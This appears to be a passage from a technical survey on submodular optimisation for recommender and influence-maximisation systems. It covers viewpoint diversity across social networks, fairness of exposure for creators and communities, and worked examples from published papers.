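So far we have taken as given how much each reader cares about each topic. In practice the system has to learn this, using only the reader's reactions to the articles it shows. Leskovec and Kanatsoulis teach a simple update. When the reader likes an article, the system multiplies the weight of each of the article's topics by a number above 1, and when the reader dislikes it, the system divides by that number. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. If the weights for politics, science and sport start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the number is 1.5, one liked science article changes them to 0.52, 0.39 and 0.09.

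In *Fair and Balanced*, Teo, Vishwanathan and Smola (2012) chose news stories with a submodular model that learned from how people viewed the page instead of from explicit ratings.

A system that always shows its current best guess may never learn that it has underestimated a reader's interest in a topic. Yisong Yue and Carlos Guestrin addressed this problem with linear submodular bandits. A bandit algorithm learns by trial, balancing the options that look best against those it knows little about. In their model, an article's appeal is again its coverage gains weighted by the reader's interests, but the system has to estimate those weights from past clicks. It builds the list greedily, adding a bonus to articles whose appeal is uncertain. If sport has an estimated weight of 0.1 but the data would also fit 0.4, the system scores a sport article as if the weight were 0.4. The bonus shrinks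 as evidence accumulates.

Researchers measure such algorithms by regret, the appeal lost while learning. Li measures regret against a greedy list built with full knowledge of the reader, since even a system with that knowledge couldn't quickly find the best list. His bound on regret holds no matter how small the differences between items are.

### When the relevance scores are biased

Learned scores can also be systematically wrong. In *Maximizing Submodular Functions for Recommendation in the Presence of Biases*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2023) found that in MovieLens genres stereotypically associated with men, the predicted relevance of films led by male actors was up to three times that of other films, although viewers rated the two groups within 6 percent of each other.

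If scores are additive, the groups don't differ in true quality, and the bias multiplies one group's scores by a constant, then giving each group a share of the list proportional to its size recovers nearly the best value. Mehrotra and Vishnoi proved that no such quota works for sums of concave functions. For any quota, and any fraction however small, there are cases in which the resulting list almost certainly has less than that fraction of the best value.

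Bias also distorts the comparison between topics. Suppose a platform scores one topic by its plain total and another by the square root of its total, a mixture close to one that Spotify has used for playlists. If each topic has one item with a true relevance of 4, the first item is worth 4 and the second is worth 2. If bias divides both relevance scores by 100, the items are worth 0.04 and 0.2, so the second wrongly ranks ahead of the first. A quota for the group doesn't correct this, because both items belong to the same group.

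Their alternative algorithm assumes that one group's scores are accurate. It runs the greedy algorithm on that group alone to decide how many places each topic gets, then fills those places with the highest-scoring items from every group, in proportion to group size. If each item has one topic, the result comes close to the best value for long enough lists, but the length required in the proof grows with the eighth power of the number of topics.

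In simulations with 50 songs chosen from 250, the algorithm kept more than 95 percent of the value achievable without bias, even when the bias was extreme. The ordinary greedy algorithm fell to 85 percent or less. The gains on MovieLens were modest. The algorithm beat both ordinary greedy and greedy with proportional quotas by at least 3 percent on 14 of 31 genre combinations.

### Readers who arrive at any time

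News readers come back several times a day, and new articles appear between visits. Wang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Stochastic Submodular Maximization with On-Demand User Requests*, study a site that must show up to k articles at each visit without knowing when or whether the reader will return. The aim is to maximise the expected number of topics the reader has clicked on by the end.

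Making a separate copy of each available article for every visit turns the limit of k articles per visit into a partition matroid, a familiar constraint in submodular maximization. If the site keeps a record of every article published and every article shown, it can choose greedily at each visit, counting topics from earlier visits as partly covered. This achieves at least half of what a site with perfect foresight could.

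No method can guarantee more than half, because the site can't take back what it has shown. Suppose it shows one article per visit, readers click on everything, and the first visit offers a choice between an article on taxes and one on schools. If the site shows the one on taxes, the next article to appear may cover taxes and health, so the reader sees two topics in two visits, when starting with schools would have given three. But if the site starts with schools, the next article could cover schools and health instead.

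Storing every article for every reader takes a lot of memory, so the researchers also designed methods that keep only a set of candidate lists for each reader. The simpler method prepares one list for each of T′ visits, the most the site expects. If the reader makes T visits, this method guarantees 1/(4(T′ − T + 1)) of the best value. That is a quarter when the forecast is exact, but only 1/44 when the site prepares for 50 visits and gets 40. A second method works with several guesses of T at once. It guarantees at most an eighth of the best value, however wrong the forecast, but needs more memory and computation.

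## Exposing people to several viewpoints as posts spread

People on a social network share posts, so a post recommended to one user can reach thousands of others. Some computer scientists therefore study the whole network instead of a single feed. They assume that a platform can add only a few recommendations, and ask which articles it should recommend to which users so that as many people as possible are exposed to more than one viewpoint. They count a user as exposed when a post reaches them, whether or not they read it.

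### How a post spreads

The usual model of how a post spreads is the independent cascade. It starts with the seeds, the people the platform shows the post to directly, and proceeds in rounds. Everyone who received the post in the previous round gets one chance to pass it to each follower who doesn't have it yet. Each attempt succeeds with a probability assigned to the link between the two people, independently of all other attempts. The process ends when a round reaches nobody new.

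Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, formalised the problem of choosing a limited number of starting people, or seeds, to reach as many people as possible. Suppose Ben follows Ana, and Cara follows both Ben and Dev. Each of the three links passes a post on with probability 0.5. Starting from Ana, the post reaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 people on average. Starting from Dev, it reaches 1.5, and starting from both, it reaches 3.125, because Cara may get it from either side but counts only once. Adding Dev to Ana therefore raises the average by 1.375, which is less than the 1.5 people the post reaches from Dev alone.

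This holds in every network, because the expected reach is an average of coverage functions. We can toss a coin for every link before the post starts to spread, and keep only the links on which the coin allows the post to pass. The post then reaches the people whom the kept links connect to a seed. Each possible seed covers a fixed set of people, in place of topics, and several seeds cover the union of their sets. If all three coins succeed in the example, Ana covers herself, Ben and Cara, and Dev covers himself and Cara, so together they cover four people. Averaging over all coin outcomes keeps the function monotone and submodular, so the expected reach of greedily chosen seeds is at least 63 percent of the best possible.

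Nobody knows a fast way to calculate the expected reach exactly, even for one set of seeds. Programs instead estimate it by simulating many cascades and averaging the results, which lowers the guarantee slightly.

### Both campaigns or neither

A post can reach a million people who already agree with it, so reach alone doesn't measure the variety of views people see. Garimella, Parotsidis and colleagues (2017), in *Balancing information exposure in social networks*, consider two opposing campaigns that are already spreading from their own supporters. The platform can add a limited number of seeds, divided between the campaigns in any proportion, and tries to maximise the expected number of people who see both campaigns or neither. In one of their examples, a platform has two opposing op-eds that each treat the other side's arguments fairly, and it must decide which people to show each one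 to. People can share both, since sharing an article doesn't commit them to its view.

This count is neither monotone nor submodular, even for one person. Someone who has seen nothing counts as 1. A post from one campaign lowers the count to 0, so the function isn't monotone. A post from the other campaign then raises it back to 1. That second post changes the count by +1 here but would have changed it by −1 if it had come first, so its marginal gain grows and the function isn't submodular.

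Different numbers would not help. For posts a and b from the two campaigns, submodularity requires

f({a}) + f({b}) ≥ f({a, b}) + f(∅).

Many people think of a filter bubble as a case where seeing only one side is worse than seeing both sides or neither. No submodular function can represent this view, because submodularity requires the values of seeing each side alone to add up to at least the value of seeing both plus the value of seeing neither. If seeing either side alone is worth less than seeing both and less than seeing neither, this requirement always fails.

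Garimella and colleagues still obtain a guarantee by splitting the network in two for each way the coins can fall. The audience is everyone who receives at least one campaign from its original supporters, and the bystanders are everyone else. As seeds are added, a person in the audience who has seen both campaigns stays balanced, and a person who has seen one becomes balanced when the other arrives. The number of balanced people in the audience is therefore monotone and submodular, and the greedy algorithm reaches at least c = 1 − 1/e of the maximum possible number. The bystanders all start out balanced because they have seen neither campaign, so new seeds can only reduce the number of them who are balanced.

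The algorithm chooses seeds greedily for the audience alone, compares the result with adding no seeds at all, and keeps whichever scores higher on the full count. Let G be the greedy score on the audience and N the expected number of bystanders. Then

best possible score ≤ G/c + N ≤ (G + N)/c ≤ (2/c) × (the larger of G and N).

The greedy seeds score at least G in total, and adding no seeds scores at least N. The better of the two therefore reaches at least c/2, or (1 − 1/e)/2, of the best score, about 32 percent. The middle step loosens the bound, and without it the same argument gives c/(1 + c), about 39 percent.

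Either percentage means little in practice because the score is already so high when the platform does nothing. One test network, on the topic of abortion, contains 279,505 Twitter (now X) users. In the simulations, the two campaigns spread over an average of 326 and 1,801 links. Each link brings in at most one new person, so the campaigns reached at most about 2,100 people beyond their original supporters, less than 1 percent of the network. Unless the groups of supporters were large, about 99 percent of users counted as balanced before the platform did anything.

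The paper therefore reports the number of people left unbalanced, but has no comparable guarantee for it. Garimella and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to decide whether some choice of seeds would leave nobody unbalanced, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a fixed factor of the minimum.

They tested their methods on six Twitter networks of 22,745 to 374,403 users, covering Brexit, fracking, Obamacare, abortion, the 2016 US election and the rivalry between iPhone and Samsung. They added 5 to 50 seeds and averaged 1,000 simulated cascades. The algorithm behind the 32 percent guarantee did worst of their own methods because it ignores the bystanders it exposes to only one side. A method called Hedge usually did best. At each step it also considers giving the same new seed to both campaigns, so that the two posts start from the same place.

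Joint seeds work especially well if the campaigns spread identically, so that any link that passes on one post also passes on the other, because they then create no bystanders who see only one side. Hedge also has the 32 percent guarantee in this case. When the campaigns spread independently, Hedge with 20 seeds left about half as many unbalanced people as seeding the most-followed users did. An adaptation of an older method for rival marketing campaigns came close to Hedge and slightly beat it in 3 of 12 comparisons.

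Giving credit for people who see neither side is hard to defend as a remedy for filter bubbles. One of Pariser's complaints was that news of a war can disappear from a reader's feed, yet such a reader counts in full toward this objective. Seeing neither side may be harmless in a dispute about phones, but it is hardly so before a referendum. There is a case for the credit, though, because a platform that pushes a divisive post to people who weren't involved is responsible if they hear only one side.

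The alternatives also have drawbacks. If only people who see both campaigns count, a bystander's value is 0 after seeing neither campaign, 0 after one and 1 after both, so the second post adds more than the first and submodularity fails again. Counting balanced people only in the audience keeps the 63 percent guarantee but leaves out how many bystanders see only one side.

### The range of leanings a person sees

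Because most debates have more than two positions, Aslay, Matakos and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing the diversity of exposure in a social network*, give every person and article a leaning between −1 and 1. A person's exposure score is the highest leaning minus the lowest, counting their own and those of the articles that reach them. The platform assigns articles to users, with limits on the number of assignments in total and per user, to maximise the expected sum of these scores over the network.

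For a reader at −0.5, an article at +0.6 widens the range from 0 to 1.1. If the reader has already seen an article at −0.2, the range is already 0.3, so the article at +0.6 adds only 0.8.

Aslay and colleagues prove submodularity case by case. An article inside the current range adds nothing, while one outside it adds its distance from the nearer end, which cannot grow as the range widens. The score is also a coverage function, in which each article covers the stretch of the scale between the reader's leaning and its own. These stretches all meet at the reader's leaning, so together they form one interval, whose length is the range.

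This depends on including the reader's own leaning. Without it, one article would have a range of 0 and the articles at −0.2 and +0.6 together would have a range of 0.8, so the second article would add more than the first.

Summing over people and averaging over the coin tosses both preserve submodularity. The limits on recommendations form a matroid, so the greedy algorithm gets at least half of the best possible score.

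Greedy selection would be very slow with ordinary simulation, because each step would need new cascades for every user-article pair. Aslay and colleagues instead work backwards from many randomly chosen people. For each person, they randomly simulate which of the links leading to that person pass articles on, and record every pair that would have brought them an article. The greedy algorithm then uses these records to score sets of recommendations. It checks which of a set's pairs appear in each record, calculates that person's range, averages the ranges and multiplies by the number of people in the network.

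With high probability, the method gets at least 1/2 − ε of the best score, and a smaller ε needs more records. The experiments used ε = 0.2, so the guarantee is 30 percent of the best score.

The experiments used 17 networks, 14 from Twitter and three from a computer science bibliography, and 25 articles with viewpoints spaced evenly from −1 to 1. In most experiments, an article was less likely to spread the further it lay from the views of the people on either end of a link. In the main setting for the smaller networks, the probability was 25 percent for a perfect match, about 9 percent at a distance of 1 and 3.4 percent at a distance of 2. An article close to users' views therefore spreads far but adds little to the range of viewpoints they see, while a distant one adds much more but tends to stop spreading.

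The researchers compared their algorithm with three simple rules. Two gave the users with the most followers either the articles closest to their views or those furthest away, and the third chose pairs by multiplying a user's number of followers by the article's distance from that user. The algorithm beat all three in every network. (The paper's summary table suggests one exception, but it has swapped two of the scores.)

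| Network | People | Best simple rule | Algorithm | Algorithm's average range per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of two opposed Twitter users | 338 | 108.6 | 129.5 | 0.38 |
| Twitter followers | 5,454 | 6,319 | 9,868 | 1.81 |
| Abortion debate | 279,505 | 965 | 2,873 | 0.01 |
| Large Twitter network | 481,523 | 25,326 | 97,899 | 0.20 |

An average of 1.81 out of a maximum of 2 would mean that most people see nearly the whole scale, but this figure depends on generous assumptions. That network has 153 links per person, so each reader would pass even an article from the opposite end of the scale to about five followers, and few real articles spread like that. In the abortion network, 50 recommendations among 279,505 people have almost no effect. In the largest network, which had the biggest gain, the sharing probabilities didn't depend on leaning, so the trade-off was absent.

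### Extreme articles

The range depends only on the two outermost leanings, so it favors extremes, much as the average distance between items on a list does. For the reader at −0.5, an article at +1 adds 1.5, after which a moderate article at +0.6 adds nothing. Where articles can spread widely, the need for people to share them limits this preference for extremes. In the network of 338 people, when leaning sharply reduced sharing, the average gap between a recommended article and its first recipient was only 0.18.

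Under the same setting, a network of 2,719 people with few links had an average gap of 1.92 out of a possible 2. The 50 recommendations there used only three different articles, nearly all at the ends of the scale, and the algorithm was sending users at one end material from the other. Field experiments would be needed to show whether such exposure changes minds, but a designer would be unlikely to choose it as a way to introduce people to the other side.

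The journal version by Matakos, Aslay and colleagues, *Maximizing the Diversity of Exposure in a Social Network*, replaces the range with a score based on the gaps between leanings. The method puts the reader's leaning, the leanings of the articles seen and the two ends of the scale in order, then adds up the squares of the gaps between neighbours. The score is 1 minus a quarter of that sum. Because the gaps are squared, large ones lower the score the most, so for a given number of articles the score is highest when the leanings are evenly spaced.

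If a new article is placed at distances x and y from its neighbours on either side, the squared gap (x + y)² becomes x² + y², and the score rises by xy/2. Adding other articles first can only bring these neighbours closer, so it never increases the gain. The score is therefore submodular, and the guarantee of one half still holds.

| Article shown to a reader at −0.5 | Gain in range | Gain under squared gaps |
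|---|---|---|
| +0.25, nothing seen before | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| +0.6, nothing seen before | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| +0.6, after an article at −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| +1, nothing seen before | 1.5 | 0 |

The best first article for this reader is now a moderate one from the other side. But the new score goes too far, because it gives no value to an article at exactly +1, even if the reader has never come across the views held there. This happens because the list already contains the ends of the scale.

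Under the formula, a person also has a positive score before any article arrives. The reader at −0.5 starts at 0.375, and somebody at 0 starts at 0.5. This doesn't affect the greedy choices, which depend only on gains. In the larger networks, the paper's averages are far below these starting scores, so they probably exclude them.

On the same 17 networks, the algorithm beat three new simple rules in 15, tied in one and lost in one, where it scored 0.433 against 0.449. Its average score was 0.122 in the largest network, where the best simple rule scored 0.051, but only 0.001 in the networks about abortion, fracking and Obamacare.

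### Differences between neighbours

Matakos and Gionis (2018), in *Tell me something my friends do not know*, measure variety between connected people. Each person i has an exposure s_i, which is −1 or 1 depending on which side's content they see. The diversity index is

sum over links between i and j of w_ij × (s_i − s_j)²,

where w_ij is the strength of the link. A link adds to the index only if the two people see opposite sides. The platform may switch the exposure of a limited number of people, and tries to make the index as large as possible.

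If everyone starts on the same side, the index is submodular but not monotone, since switching one of two friends creates a difference and switching the other as well removes it. The index is not submodular when friends start on opposite sides, because switching one of them lowers it, but switching the same person after the other has switched raises it.

Matakos and Gionis present a proof that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result. But the proof uses a network with negative link strengths, which their definition rules out, so it doesn't establish this for the networks they study.

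In practice, a greedy algorithm did very well by adding the most useful person at each step, then repeatedly dropping one at random and looking for a better replacement. One test network had 80 Twitter users and 1,403 links, 90 of which joined people who saw opposite sides. Switching the side that a tenth of the users saw raised that number to 425, and an exact method could do no better. In a network of 18,893 followers of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton with 269,696 links, switching 1 percent of the users raised the number of links between people who saw opposite sides from 28,164 to 117,950. Gains this large from switching so few people depend on users with many connections.

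The index would reach its maximum if every left-wing feed were next to a right-wing one, even though each person would still see only one side. The measure makes sense if friends discuss what they have read, but the model leaves this out. Switching someone's exposure also means completely replacing the side they see, which a handful of recommended articles is unlikely to do.

### Three or more campaigns

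In *Balancing spreads of influence in a social network*, Becker, Corò and colleagues (2019) extend the balance objective to any fixed number of campaigns. They count the people who see either no campaigns or at least a required number.

If all campaigns spread identically, a fast algorithm can still guarantee a constant fraction of the best score. The platform can give several campaigns to the same seed, and they all arrive together.

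If the campaigns spread independently, the problem becomes much harder once each person must see at least three of them. For a person who has seen one campaign and needs two more, the next campaign adds 0 and the one after it adds 1, so a seed may add nothing until the platform finds a second seed that supplies the other missing campaign. When the requirement is two, everyone in the audience is at most one campaign short, which is why the split into audience and bystanders worked.

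Becker and colleagues prove that the harder problem is at least as difficult as finding the group of k people in a network with the most links among themselves. Under a standard assumption about the limits of computation, no fast algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best score. For a requirement of three, their algorithm guarantees a fraction proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. In a network of a million people, that fraction is on the order of a thousandth.

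Partial credit would remove this difficulty. Suppose a person's score rises by 1 for the first viewpoint, 1/2 for the second and 1/4 for the third. This is a concave function of the number of viewpoints seen, so the total is submodular, and if the only limit is on the number of seeds, the greedy algorithm is again guaranteed at least about 63 percent of the best possible total. But the first viewpoint then adds the most to the score, and a person who has heard only one side scores higher than a person who has heard nothing, whereas Becker's objective counts hearing only one side as a failure.

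### Simulated readers

None of these five papers tested its recommendations on real people. Becker's is theoretical, and the other four either simulated the spread of posts or simply switched people's exposure in a computer model. The journal version of Aslay's work uses a new score on the same networks, again in simulation.

The simulations depend on sharing probabilities that are hard to estimate. For the case in which both campaigns spread identically, Garimella and colleagues estimated the chance that user v passes on a post by user u as

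(R(u, v) + 1) / (R(v) + 2),

where R(u, v) is the number of times v retweeted u, and R(v) is the total number of retweets by v. This measures how large a part of v's retweets came from u, which is different from how often v retweets what u posts. A user with a single recorded retweet, of u, gets a probability of 2/3 however many of u's posts they ignored. For campaigns that spread independently, the formula also takes account of how often v retweets each side.

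People use methods for choosing whom to inform first in practice as well as in simulations. *Detecting and Mitigating Bias*, a paper mainly about spreading information equally between groups, mentions campaigns to distribute medicines and to spread information about maternal and child health.

The examples in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in Algorithms Used to Disseminate Information* (2024) are about how far help or a single message spreads, and don't involve showing people opposing views.

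## Sharing exposure between creators and between communities

A platform can give every reader a varied feed and still direct nearly all of its readers' attention to a few creators. It can also spread a message widely through one community and hardly at all through another. Both problems concern the whole system, so you can't detect them by scoring one person's list.

### Varied lists from a narrow catalogue

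Suppose a system picks two posts for each of two readers from the seven posts A to G.

| System | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Topics per reader | Different posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixed list for both | A, E | A, E | 2 | 2 |
| A specialist list for each | A, B | E, F | 1 | 4 |

Individual diversity is the variety within what one person sees, and aggregate diversity is the variety across everything the system shows. The first system has high individual diversity and low aggregate diversity, and the second has the reverse.

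Catalogue coverage, a common measure of aggregate diversity, is the share of items that reach at least one person. Coverage is 29 percent for the first system and 57 percent for the second. But an item counts in full even if only one person in a million sees it, so researchers also use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is half the average absolute difference in exposure between two items drawn at random (possibly the same one twice), divided by the average exposure. It is 0 when all items get equal exposure and close to 1 when one item in a large catalogue gets all the exposure. The first system scores 0.71 and the second 0.43.

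The two kinds of diversity also differ on real data. Antikacioglu, Bajpai and Ravi (2018), in *A New System-Wide Diversity Measure for Recommendations with Efficient Algorithms*, recommended 20 films each to MovieLens users from a catalogue of about 3,600. Precision in the table is the share of recommended films that the user had rated 3 or higher in ratings hidden from the system.

| Method | Average distance within lists | Films shown to anybody | Gini coefficient | Precision |
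|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.157 | 38.6% | 0.918 | 0.244 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | 0.172 | 37.1% | 0.925 | 0.233 |
| Their method, tuned for films | 0.158 | 55.9% | 0.893 | 0.245 |

Maximal marginal relevance made the lists more varied, but the system then showed slightly fewer films and shared exposure a little less equally. (The paper prints 1 minus the usual Gini coefficient, converted here.)

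One method adds two capped coverage functions to the total relevance. The first counts how many films from each genre each user gets, up to a cap. The second counts how many users in each group, such as an age group, get each film, also up to a cap. Once a film reaches its cap among users in their twenties, its score in the second function rises only if it is recommended to other age groups.

If every film has one genre and every user one type, a network flow program finds the best set of recommendations. With overlapping genres the problem is NP-hard, and the paper uses the greedy algorithm. It claims a guarantee of 1 − 1/e of the optimal value, but limiting each user to a fixed number of recommendations is a partition matroid constraint, for which plain greedy selection guarantees only half.

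The choice of caps matters more than the algorithm here. Antikacioglu and his co-authors set each film's caps in proportion to its past audience, and they suggest using the method for news, with readers and articles sorted by political alignment. Caps set this way would give little credit for showing a left-wing article to right-wing readers. A designer who wants articles to reach readers on the other side has to raise the caps for those readers.

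### Exposure for the items

An item's exposure adds up the attention it gets from every user at every position. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, write the exposure of item j as

v_j = sum over users i and positions k of P_ijk × b_k,

where P_ijk is the probability that user i gets item j at position k, and b_k is the chance that a user looks at position k. The probabilities allow the system to draw each list from a lottery, so that two items can share a top place that only one can hold at a time.

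Small differences in relevance can produce large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, imagine six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. If attention at position k is proportional to 1/log(1 + k), a standard assumption, sorting by relevance gives the women 45 percent less exposure than the men. (Singh and Joachims say 30 percent, but their formula gives average exposures of 0.71 and 0.39.)

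Singh and Joachims then looked for the most relevant lottery that gave the two groups the same average exposure. This requirement lowered the attention-weighted relevance of the list by only 0.4 percent. The loss is larger when the groups' scores differ a lot. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would reduce the list's value to employers by more than a fifth, because the rule ignores relevance. They therefore also consider making exposure proportional to relevance.

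They see this as a different goal from diversity. A diversified list still serves only the user, while a fairness rule gives the items a claim of their own, even at the user's expense. The mathematics is close, though, because a designer can replace the hard rule with a concave function g of each item's exposure and maximise

(total relevance, weighted by attention) + λ × (sum over items of g(v_j)).

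A concave function of an item's exposure is submodular, just like a concave function of a topic's total relevance. If the system chooses recommendations by lottery, the objective is concave in the probabilities, so a program can get as close to the best value as needed, rather than only guaranteeing a fraction of it.

### Linear, logarithmic and worst-off objectives

*Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) maximises objectives of this kind by sorting repeatedly. In each round, the system sorts every user's items by relevance plus a bonus, then blends the new rankings with the old ones. The bonus is λ times the slope of g at the item's current exposure.

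If g is linear, every item gets the same bonus and the rankings don't change, because total attention is fixed and total exposure is the same however it is divided. A small creator with slightly lower relevance scores than a large one may then get no exposure.

If g is a logarithm, the bonus is λ/v_j. Suppose λ is 10, a large creator's post has a relevance of 0.50 and 10,000 views, and a small creator's has 0.48 and 100 views. The bonuses are 0.001 and 0.1, so the small creator's post ranks first. It stays first until it has about 480 views and its bonus has shrunk to 0.021. With a logarithm, equal percentage gains count equally, so going from 100 views to 110 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 11,000. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so every item has to get some exposure, even spam. Do and colleagues add a small constant to the exposure to avoid the infinite value.

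A worst-off objective depends only on the exposure of the least exposed item. A creator with little exposure gets no help until those with even less have caught up. If the system then raises the second-least exposed item, and so on, exposure becomes as equal as the number of recommendation slots allows, regardless of relevance.

Views from people who don't want an item are worth little to its creator. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, therefore measure an item's impact by its views, weighted by relevance. In their example, two users are each shown one item. User 1's relevance scores are 0.8 for item 1 and 0.3 for item 2, and user 2's are 0.5 and 0.4. The table covers the cases they work out and adds the worst-off objective.

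| Objective | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of impacts | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure proportional to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Sum of logarithms | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Worst-off item | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The total also measures value to users, so the last column shows how each objective affects them. Maximising the sum shows item 1 to both users. Maximising the sum of logarithms, which economists call Nash welfare, gives each item one user and reduces the total by 8 percent. The worst-off objective reduces it by 22 percent, because it also gives item 2 about a third of user 1's exposure, even though item 2 is a poor match for that user.

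Here, proportional exposure gives item 2 its share of views, but all from user 2, and the item ends up with less impact than under a random choice. In simulations with 100 users, 50 items and a strong bias towards popular items, sorting by relevance left 80 percent of items with at least 10 percent less impact than under random ranking. Proportional exposure did this to 40 percent of items, and maximizing Nash welfare did it to almost none.

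Saito and Joachims also show how to adjust the balance between the two aims, by multiplying each item's logarithm by its total relevance raised to a power. A power of 0 gives Nash welfare, and higher powers favour the more relevant items. In the simulations, a power of 1 gave users almost the same value as proportional exposure, with a loss of about 4 percent in the worst case.

Helping the very worst-off can greatly reduce total value. Do and colleagues tested their objectives on suggesting mutual contacts to 13,000 Twitter users, where each person is both a reader and an item. Replacing a plain sum with a curve that flattens very sharply raised the combined value for the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but total value fell from 17,000 to 6,400. Everyone else lost about 67 units for each unit the worst-off tenth gained. They also proved that a penalty on inequality alone can reduce everyone's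 value to zero in this setting, because zero for everyone is perfectly equal. An increasing concave function avoids this because taking value from someone never raises the objective unless somebody else gains.

Do and Usunier let a designer optimise the Gini coefficient directly. They sort the items from least to most exposed and give them falling weights. With seven posts, the least exposed has weight 1, the next has 6/7, and so on down to 1/7 for the most exposed. Because total exposure is fixed, maximising the weighted sum of exposures minimises the Gini coefficient. A designer can weight users in the same way, for instance to favour the worst-served quarter, so that fairness to creators doesn't leave them worse off. On music and film data, this gave better trade-offs than methods that optimised substitutes for the Gini coefficient, which is expected because the test used the same measure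 that the method optimises.

In all these methods, changing one user's list changes the right bonus for everyone else's. A program could compute all the lists together, but users arrive one at a time. *Fast Online Ranking with Fairness of Exposure* (2022) gives an algorithm that produces each ranking as the user arrives, with little more computation than sorting. It works for smooth concave functions, so it doesn't cover the worst-off objective or the Gini weights.

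Do and colleagues treat items and creators as the same for simplicity, but one creator can post many items. If a function such as log(1 + v) is applied to each post's views v, ten posts with 10 views each score 24.0 in total, while one post with 100 views scores 4.6. A creator could then gain exposure by cutting one video into ten. Applying the function to the creator's total views removes this incentive, as long as the platform can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

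### Which communities a message reaches

Equal exposure for items does not determine who sees them. Suppose there are two articles, one left-wing and one right-wing, and 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing readers each see one of them. If each article reaches only its own side, both get 50 views and the Gini coefficient is 0. The result is the same if each article reaches 25 readers from each side. To distinguish these cases, a score has to count each article's readers by community.

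Rahmattalabi, Jabbari and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Influence Maximization*, do this for messages that spread from person to person under the independent cascade model. If community c has N_c members and the message reaches an expected fraction u_c of them, they choose the starting people to maximise

sum over communities of N_c × u_c^α / α, with α below 1,

and use N_c × log(u_c) when α is 0. At α = 1 the score would be plain reach, and a lower α gives more weight to communities with little reach. They derive this family from principles of welfare economics, such as that the score must rise when one community gains and none loses.

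Consider two campaigns in communities of 80 and 20 people. The table leaves out the constant factor 1/α.

| Score | First campaign: 50 and 2 people | Second campaign: 40 and 8 people |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 52 | 48 |
| Square root (α = 1/2) | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Logarithm (α = 0) | −83.7 | −73.8 |
| Fraction reached in the worst-off community | 10% | 40% |

The first campaign scores slightly higher under the square root, and the second scores clearly higher under the logarithm, with the ranking changing at an α of about 0.44. The value of reaching one more person depends only on the fraction of their community already reached. At the first campaign's reach, a person in the small community counts 2.5 times as much as one in the large community under the square root, and 6.25 times as much under the logarithm. Both curves give diminishing returns, so submodularity doesn't determine which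 campaign is fairer. Rahmattalabi and colleagues suggest choosing the highest α that leaves a tolerable gap between communities.

The reach within each community is monotone and submodular, and an increasing concave function preserves both properties, so the greedy algorithm applies. Rahmattalabi and colleagues claim the 1 − 1/e guarantee for the whole family. But the guarantee requires a score of zero for the empty set, where the logarithm and the scores for negative α are minus infinity. Adding a small constant to u_c and subtracting the starting score makes the score zero there, but the guarantee then applies only to this modified score.

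The main test concerned landslide warnings in Sitka, Alaska. It used interviews and voter lists to simulate a network of 5,940 people in 16 communities, defined by age, politics and length of residence. Depending on α, the gap between the best- and worst-reached communities ranged from 4 to 26 percentage points, and total reach was between 36 and 5 percent below what the same number of starting people could achieve without regard to fairness. This loss, called the price of fairness, shrank as the number of starting people grew. In smaller simulations, differences in how well connected the communities were increased the loss by up to 25 percent, while differences in community size increased it by less than 4 percent.

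The gap between the most- and least-reached communities is a crude measure of fairness. Suppose one outcome reaches 10, 50 and 90 percent of three equal-sized communities, and another reaches 6, 59 and 85 percent. Total reach is the same and the gap falls from 80 points to 79, but the worst-off community loses 40 percent of its reach. Every function in the family scores the first outcome higher. Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that no function satisfying their other principles always favours the smaller gap. They treat this as a limitation, although in this example the smaller gap is hardly fairer.

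Early programs for this objective could handle only a few hundred people. *Scalable Fair Influence Maximization* (Rui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the difficulty to estimation. Simulated cascades give an estimate of u_c that is right on average, but raising that estimate to a power between 0 and 1 makes it too low on average. If the true fraction is 0.5 and simulations give 0.3 or 0.7 equally often, the average square root is 0.692 instead of 0.707. The paper rewrites the power as a sum of whole-number powers, each of which has an unbiased estimate, and combines this with the method of working backwards from randomly chosen people. For α between 0 and 1, the resulting greedy program comes within any chosen margin of the 63 percent guarantee with high probability, but it is efficient only when there are few communities.

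### The worst-off community

The strictest goal is to maximise the fraction reached in the worst-off community. Tsang, Wilder and colleagues (2019), in *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization*, use an example with four people to show that this goal is not submodular. Xavier and Ann form one community, Bob and Cleo form the other, and there are no links between any of them. If the message has reached only Ann and Bob, the fraction reached is one half in each community, and adding Xavier leaves the minimum at one half. If the message has also reached Cleo, adding Xavier raises the minimum from one half to 1. Xavier therefore adds more to the larger set, which cannot happen with a submodular function.

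Plain greedy selection can get stuck when the objective is to maximize the minimum exposure across communities. With three unconnected communities and nobody reached yet, the minimum stays at zero whoever is selected first, so the objective gives no basis for choosing one person over another.

In theory, this goal can reduce total reach by an unlimited factor. Suppose we choose one person to start a message, and each link passes it on with probability 0.1. One part of the network is a popular person with 1,000 followers. The other is a linked pair, one of whom is the only member of a small community. Starting with the popular person reaches 101 people on average but nobody in the small community. The fairest choice is the member of the pair outside the small community, who reaches 1.1 people on average.

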